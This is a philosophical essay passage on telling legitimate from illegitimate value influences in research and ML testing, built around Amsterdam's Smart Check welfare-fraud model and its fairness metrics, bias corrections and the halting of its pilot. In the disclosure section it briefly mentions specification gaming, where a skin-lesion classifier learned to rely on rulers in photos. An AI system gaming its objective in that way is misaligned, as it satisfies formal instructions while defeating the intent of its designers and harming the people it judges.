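A supplier might demand more evidence because a wrong flag could put someone in jail, or leave failed tests out of its report because it wants the contract. Both choices rely on values, but most people would accept the first and condemn the second. In *The New Demarcation Problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) argue that philosophers should stop debating the value-free ideal and work out how to tell legitimate from illegitimate influences of values. The title alludes to the older problem of telling science from non-science. In a talk of the same title, Holman places the line for values somewhere between managing the risk of error, which always involves values, and distorting the research.

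Holman and Wilholt sort the proposed solutions by what is supposed to make a value's influence legitimate. Douglas looks at the role the value plays. Janet Kourany looks at which value it is, and argues that anti-racist values point to a more general standard, according to the PSA symposium summary *The New Demarcation Problem* (2022). Other philosophers focus more on how the choice of values is made. A tester could leave the choice to the reader, disclose it, follow a convention or defer to the public. *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"?* (2022), which covers fifty years of environmental and health policy, casts doubt on whether any single strategy suits every audience.

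The city of Amsterdam tried parts of several of these when it built a program called Smart Check.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

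The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56 for further investigation, but city staff made the final decision on each application.

The city also had to decide what would count as fair. The table gives the first model's results on four measures, taken from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

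| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted that harm to fall equally on every group. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

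That choice was defensible, but it means two groups can count as equal even when people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to be flagged in one than in the other. The false positive share equals the false positive rate, which is the chance that such a person is flagged, multiplied by the share of the group that needed no investigation. Calculated from the table, the share that needed no investigation was about 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for non-Dutch ones. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7 per cent to match the Dutch one, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have faced a 34 per cent chance of a flag (13.7 ÷ 40.3), compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong.

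The data scientists corrected the first model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This almost removed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people.

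### The objection to the purpose and the pilot

Before these tests, the city had presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council replied that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Goelzer (2024) lists its reasons in *Slimme Check*, an account on the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam. The council thought that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the city was using people's data without democratic control, and that this was disproportionate when so few applications had irregularities. It put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent.

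The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the system. This addressed the complaint about age but not the council's main objection, which was to using such a system on welfare applicants at all.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, which reversed the first model's bias. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. According to Goelzer's more favourable account, the city's evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has published the data behind its account, which makes that account easier for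 outsiders to check, but the city did the underlying calculations and couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

Lighthouse Reports suspects the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. Suppose 70 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, and the model makes errors at the same rates as the first version did for Dutch applicants. It would flag about 31 of the 70, along with 240 people who had done nothing wrong.

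In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own tests had shown that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Conditional reporting

Betz's advice to hedge a claim and Jeffrey's advice to report only probabilities both suggest how to avoid choosing for other people. Testers can publish results for many metrics, cut-offs and cost ratios, and let readers apply their own values. Amsterdam's report could have said that the correction helped if fairness means equal false positive shares, and made things worse if fairness means equal false discovery rates. A migrants' group and a budget officer could both have relied on such a report. It would also have shown the elected city council, before the pilot, that reducing one inequality had increased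 another.

But somebody has to choose what goes on the menu. The journalists checked whether the city's model was biased against parents, which the city had not done. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing every such combination soon becomes impossible. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide applicants into 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would leave an average of 50 people in each, most of whom would never be flagged. Differences between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

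Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, also describes two practical problems. Readers may not understand the technical language needed to state uncertainty accurately, and experts can't always put into words the habits and know-how behind their choices.

A public summary can omit the conditions as easily as a certificate can, and the IEEE committee wants a summary number that the public can understand. Schroeder's *Democratic Values* gives the example of the 1996 Global Burden of Disease Study, which reported that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11 per cent of the world's disease burden. The study gave less weight to health losses far in the future, and more to losses in the middle years of life. Without those two choices, the figure falls from 10.5 to 5.6 per cent. The researchers published this recalculation themselves, but they didn't qualify their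 headline claim, and many others repeated it.

Conditional reporting works best for readers who can act on their own values, as a patient can when deciding whether to have a biopsy. It is less useful to welfare applicants, who can't choose their own cut-off. A longer list of options would also have been of little use to the Participation Council, unless it included having no such model.

### Disclosure

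The philosopher Kevin Elliott recommends that scientists disclose the values behind their choices. According to Nyrup's summary, Elliott argues that disclosure lets people know that relying on a result may promote values they reject. It may also let them rework the result using their own values, or influence the scientists' choices beforehand. Disclosure also supports other remedies, such as consulting the people affected.

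Nyrup distinguishes two kinds of disclosure. Retrospective disclosure covers the values that motivated or influenced a choice, and prospective disclosure covers what relying on the system is likely to do to things people care about. Which kind people need depends on how values enter the system:

- Designers have to turn a vague goal into a precise task. For example, an employer may define a good employee by sales figures because teamwork is hard to measure. The designers can usually explain such a choice, so retrospective disclosure works well.
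- Designers also affect which errors are likely. They can state how they weighted false positives and false negatives, but if the training data are biased, the harm may become visible only when someone checks what happened to people.
- A system may satisfy its formal instructions in a way nobody intended, which researchers call specification gaming. One program for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more likely to appear next to a ruler in the training photographs. Its designers had no motive to disclose, because they hadn't chosen this.

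Smart Check supports Nyrup's distinction. The city was unusually open about its aims and gave journalists several versions of the model. Its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the data sources, the human checks and the assessments of the model's impact. According to the entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judges applications better than staff do. Both claims rested on tests before the pilot, and the journalists' analysis of the pilot contradicts them. Women bore more of the model's errors, but nobody had decided that they should, so even a complete account of the designers' values could not have revealed the problem in advance.

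Schroeder objects more generally that learning about the values behind a result makes people trust it less, as learning about a scientist's conflict of interest does, unless they can work out how those values affected it. Schroeder counted more than ten value choices that noticeably affected the disease study, and a non-expert could not work out how they interacted. In such cases, disclosure does little more than warn people that values affected the result.

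A warning is still useful under evidential criteria, since the IEEE committee counts informed distrust as a success. But it helps people less if they can't refuse to deal with the system. The Participation Council heard in detail about the model's purpose, data and bias tests, and came to distrust it for reasons it could explain, but it had no power to stop the project. Members of the city council learned about the pilot only in the month the city had set for its launch. Telling them earlier would have helped, provided they could also vote on it.

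### Convention

In 2009 Torsten Wilholt offered a different reason to trust research that involves values. Scientists constantly rely on results they can't check. If every laboratory balanced false positives against false negatives according to its own values, its readers would have to find out what those values were. With a shared standard, such as a 5 per cent significance level, readers already know what balance was used. A different standard could work equally well if everyone followed it, just as people can drive on either side of the road if they all choose the same one.

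Wilholt's view also gives an answer to the demarcation problem. Researchers are biased if they break a shared standard to make the result they want more likely. One of Wilholt's examples is research on bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like the hormone oestrogen. Some industry-funded studies tested it on a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Other scientists could object to this without first settling how to weigh a chemical company's profits against public health.

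The comparison with driving fails when errors harm some people more than others. Nobody loses much if a country drives on the left, but a convention that allows more wrongful flags is worse for the people flagged. Scientists who read each other's papers may care mainly that everyone uses the same standard, but a welfare applicant has good reason to care which standard it is, because a convention can make verdicts predictable without making them fair.

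Amsterdam had no settled convention for choosing among the four measures of fairness. If Dutch cities had shared one, people could have compared Amsterdam's model with Rotterdam's, and neither city could have picked its measure after seeing the results. (There is no sign that Amsterdam did this.) The EU's standards process may eventually produce such conventions.

A convention about when to stop testing would probably have made more difference. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. No pilot could meet that standard, because some small difference between groups is always possible. Some of the team wanted about another year of testing, but without a limit agreed in advance, nobody could say what result would be good enough.

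Suppose the city had decided beforehand to reject any model under which one group was more than 20 per cent more likely than another to be wrongly flagged. The 22 per cent gap between women and men would have exceeded that limit, although the city would still have had to decide how to allow for chance. A limit of 25 per cent would have allowed the same gap. The city could also have applied its limit to the caseworkers, and might have found that neither they nor the model met it. It would then have had to fix the old process instead of returning to it.

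### Public decision

Schroeder thinks that scientists who can't avoid a value judgement should use democratic values, roughly those of the public or its representatives, for their main results. They could then add an alternative analysis based on other values. They might learn the public's values from surveys, referendums or panels of citizens, but they would have to filter out illegitimate values, such as racist ones, and correct values that rest on factual mistakes. Two competent teams with opposite politics should then reach roughly the same main results, and people could rely on these without studying the methods. People who disagreed with the majority would at least have had their views counted.

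In Philip Kitcher's related ideal, which he calls well-ordered science, science follows what people with different outlooks would agree on if they understood the facts and took each other's needs seriously. Kitcher applies this to the choice of research projects as well as to the standards of evidence. Schroeder's proposal covers only value judgements within research and leaves scientists free to choose their topics. The Participation Council's main complaint was about whether the city should use such a model at all, so Kitcher's ideal addresses it more directly.

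Minorities pose a problem for both. Schroeder imagines Sally, who worries far more than most people about risks to her health. If a study based on the public's values finds a pesticide safe, she should accept that the government may permit it, but she can reasonably want a stricter test before using it in her own garden. Welfare applicants don't have that option, because the city's choice applies to all of them. Schroeder suggests that democratic principles may require giving extra weight to the values of groups that have suffered exclusion. That would have strengthened the Participation Council's position, but Schroeder doesn't say how much extra weight to give.

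Majorities can also be wrong about what a minority wants. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who didn't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Voters could therefore approve a system like Smart Check because they mistakenly believe applicants are comfortable with it. The study also found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly.

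Another objection is that most people lack the expertise to choose between a false positive share and a false positive rate. But without knowing these terms, a panel could still discuss whether it is acceptable for a blameless non-Dutch applicant to have a 34 per cent chance of being flagged when a blameless Dutch applicant has a 26 per cent chance. Statisticians could then work out which measures fit the panel's answer. This process takes time and money, so Schroeder would have scientific societies, rather than individual researchers, find out what the public values.

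The public may also have values that scientists find abhorrent. Schroeder, in *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, imagines a public that wants researchers to doubt black patients' reports of pain but believe white patients' reports. Researchers clearly should refuse, but it is harder to say what rule would justify refusing. Letting them refuse whenever they strongly disagree would protect their consciences rather than the patients. They could instead be allowed to refuse when the public makes a grave moral error, but they would disagree about what counts as one, so their own values would still shape the results.

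Schroeder responds that majorities have authority only because citizens are equals, so they have no authority to impose values that deny this equality, such as racist or misogynistic ones. This gives a principled reason to reject the public's view in the pain example, but it settles few other cases. Suppose voters would accept ten needless investigations of welfare applicants to prevent one wrongful payment. Some people would say this treats the poor as second-class citizens, while others would call it a harsh but legitimate policy. People would then also disagree about the limit on what the public may decide.

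Amsterdam already had democratic institutions that could have decided, but it used them late. Groot Wassink ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council endorsed this in April 2024. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The Participation Council no longer existed. The city council had voted in January 2024 to withdraw the rules that established it, after an evaluation found that the system wasn't working properly, according to the city government's official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The notice doesn't mention Smart Check. In it, the city said it would consult organisations representing benefit recipients while it prepared a replacement.

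An earlier vote might have stopped the project or given it a mandate. De Koning doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported the project. He may well have been right, because the council's members disagreed with the city about what the software was for. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. That algorithm would also have needed a metric, a cut-off and a test for bias, but benefit recipients would have had much more reason to help choose them.
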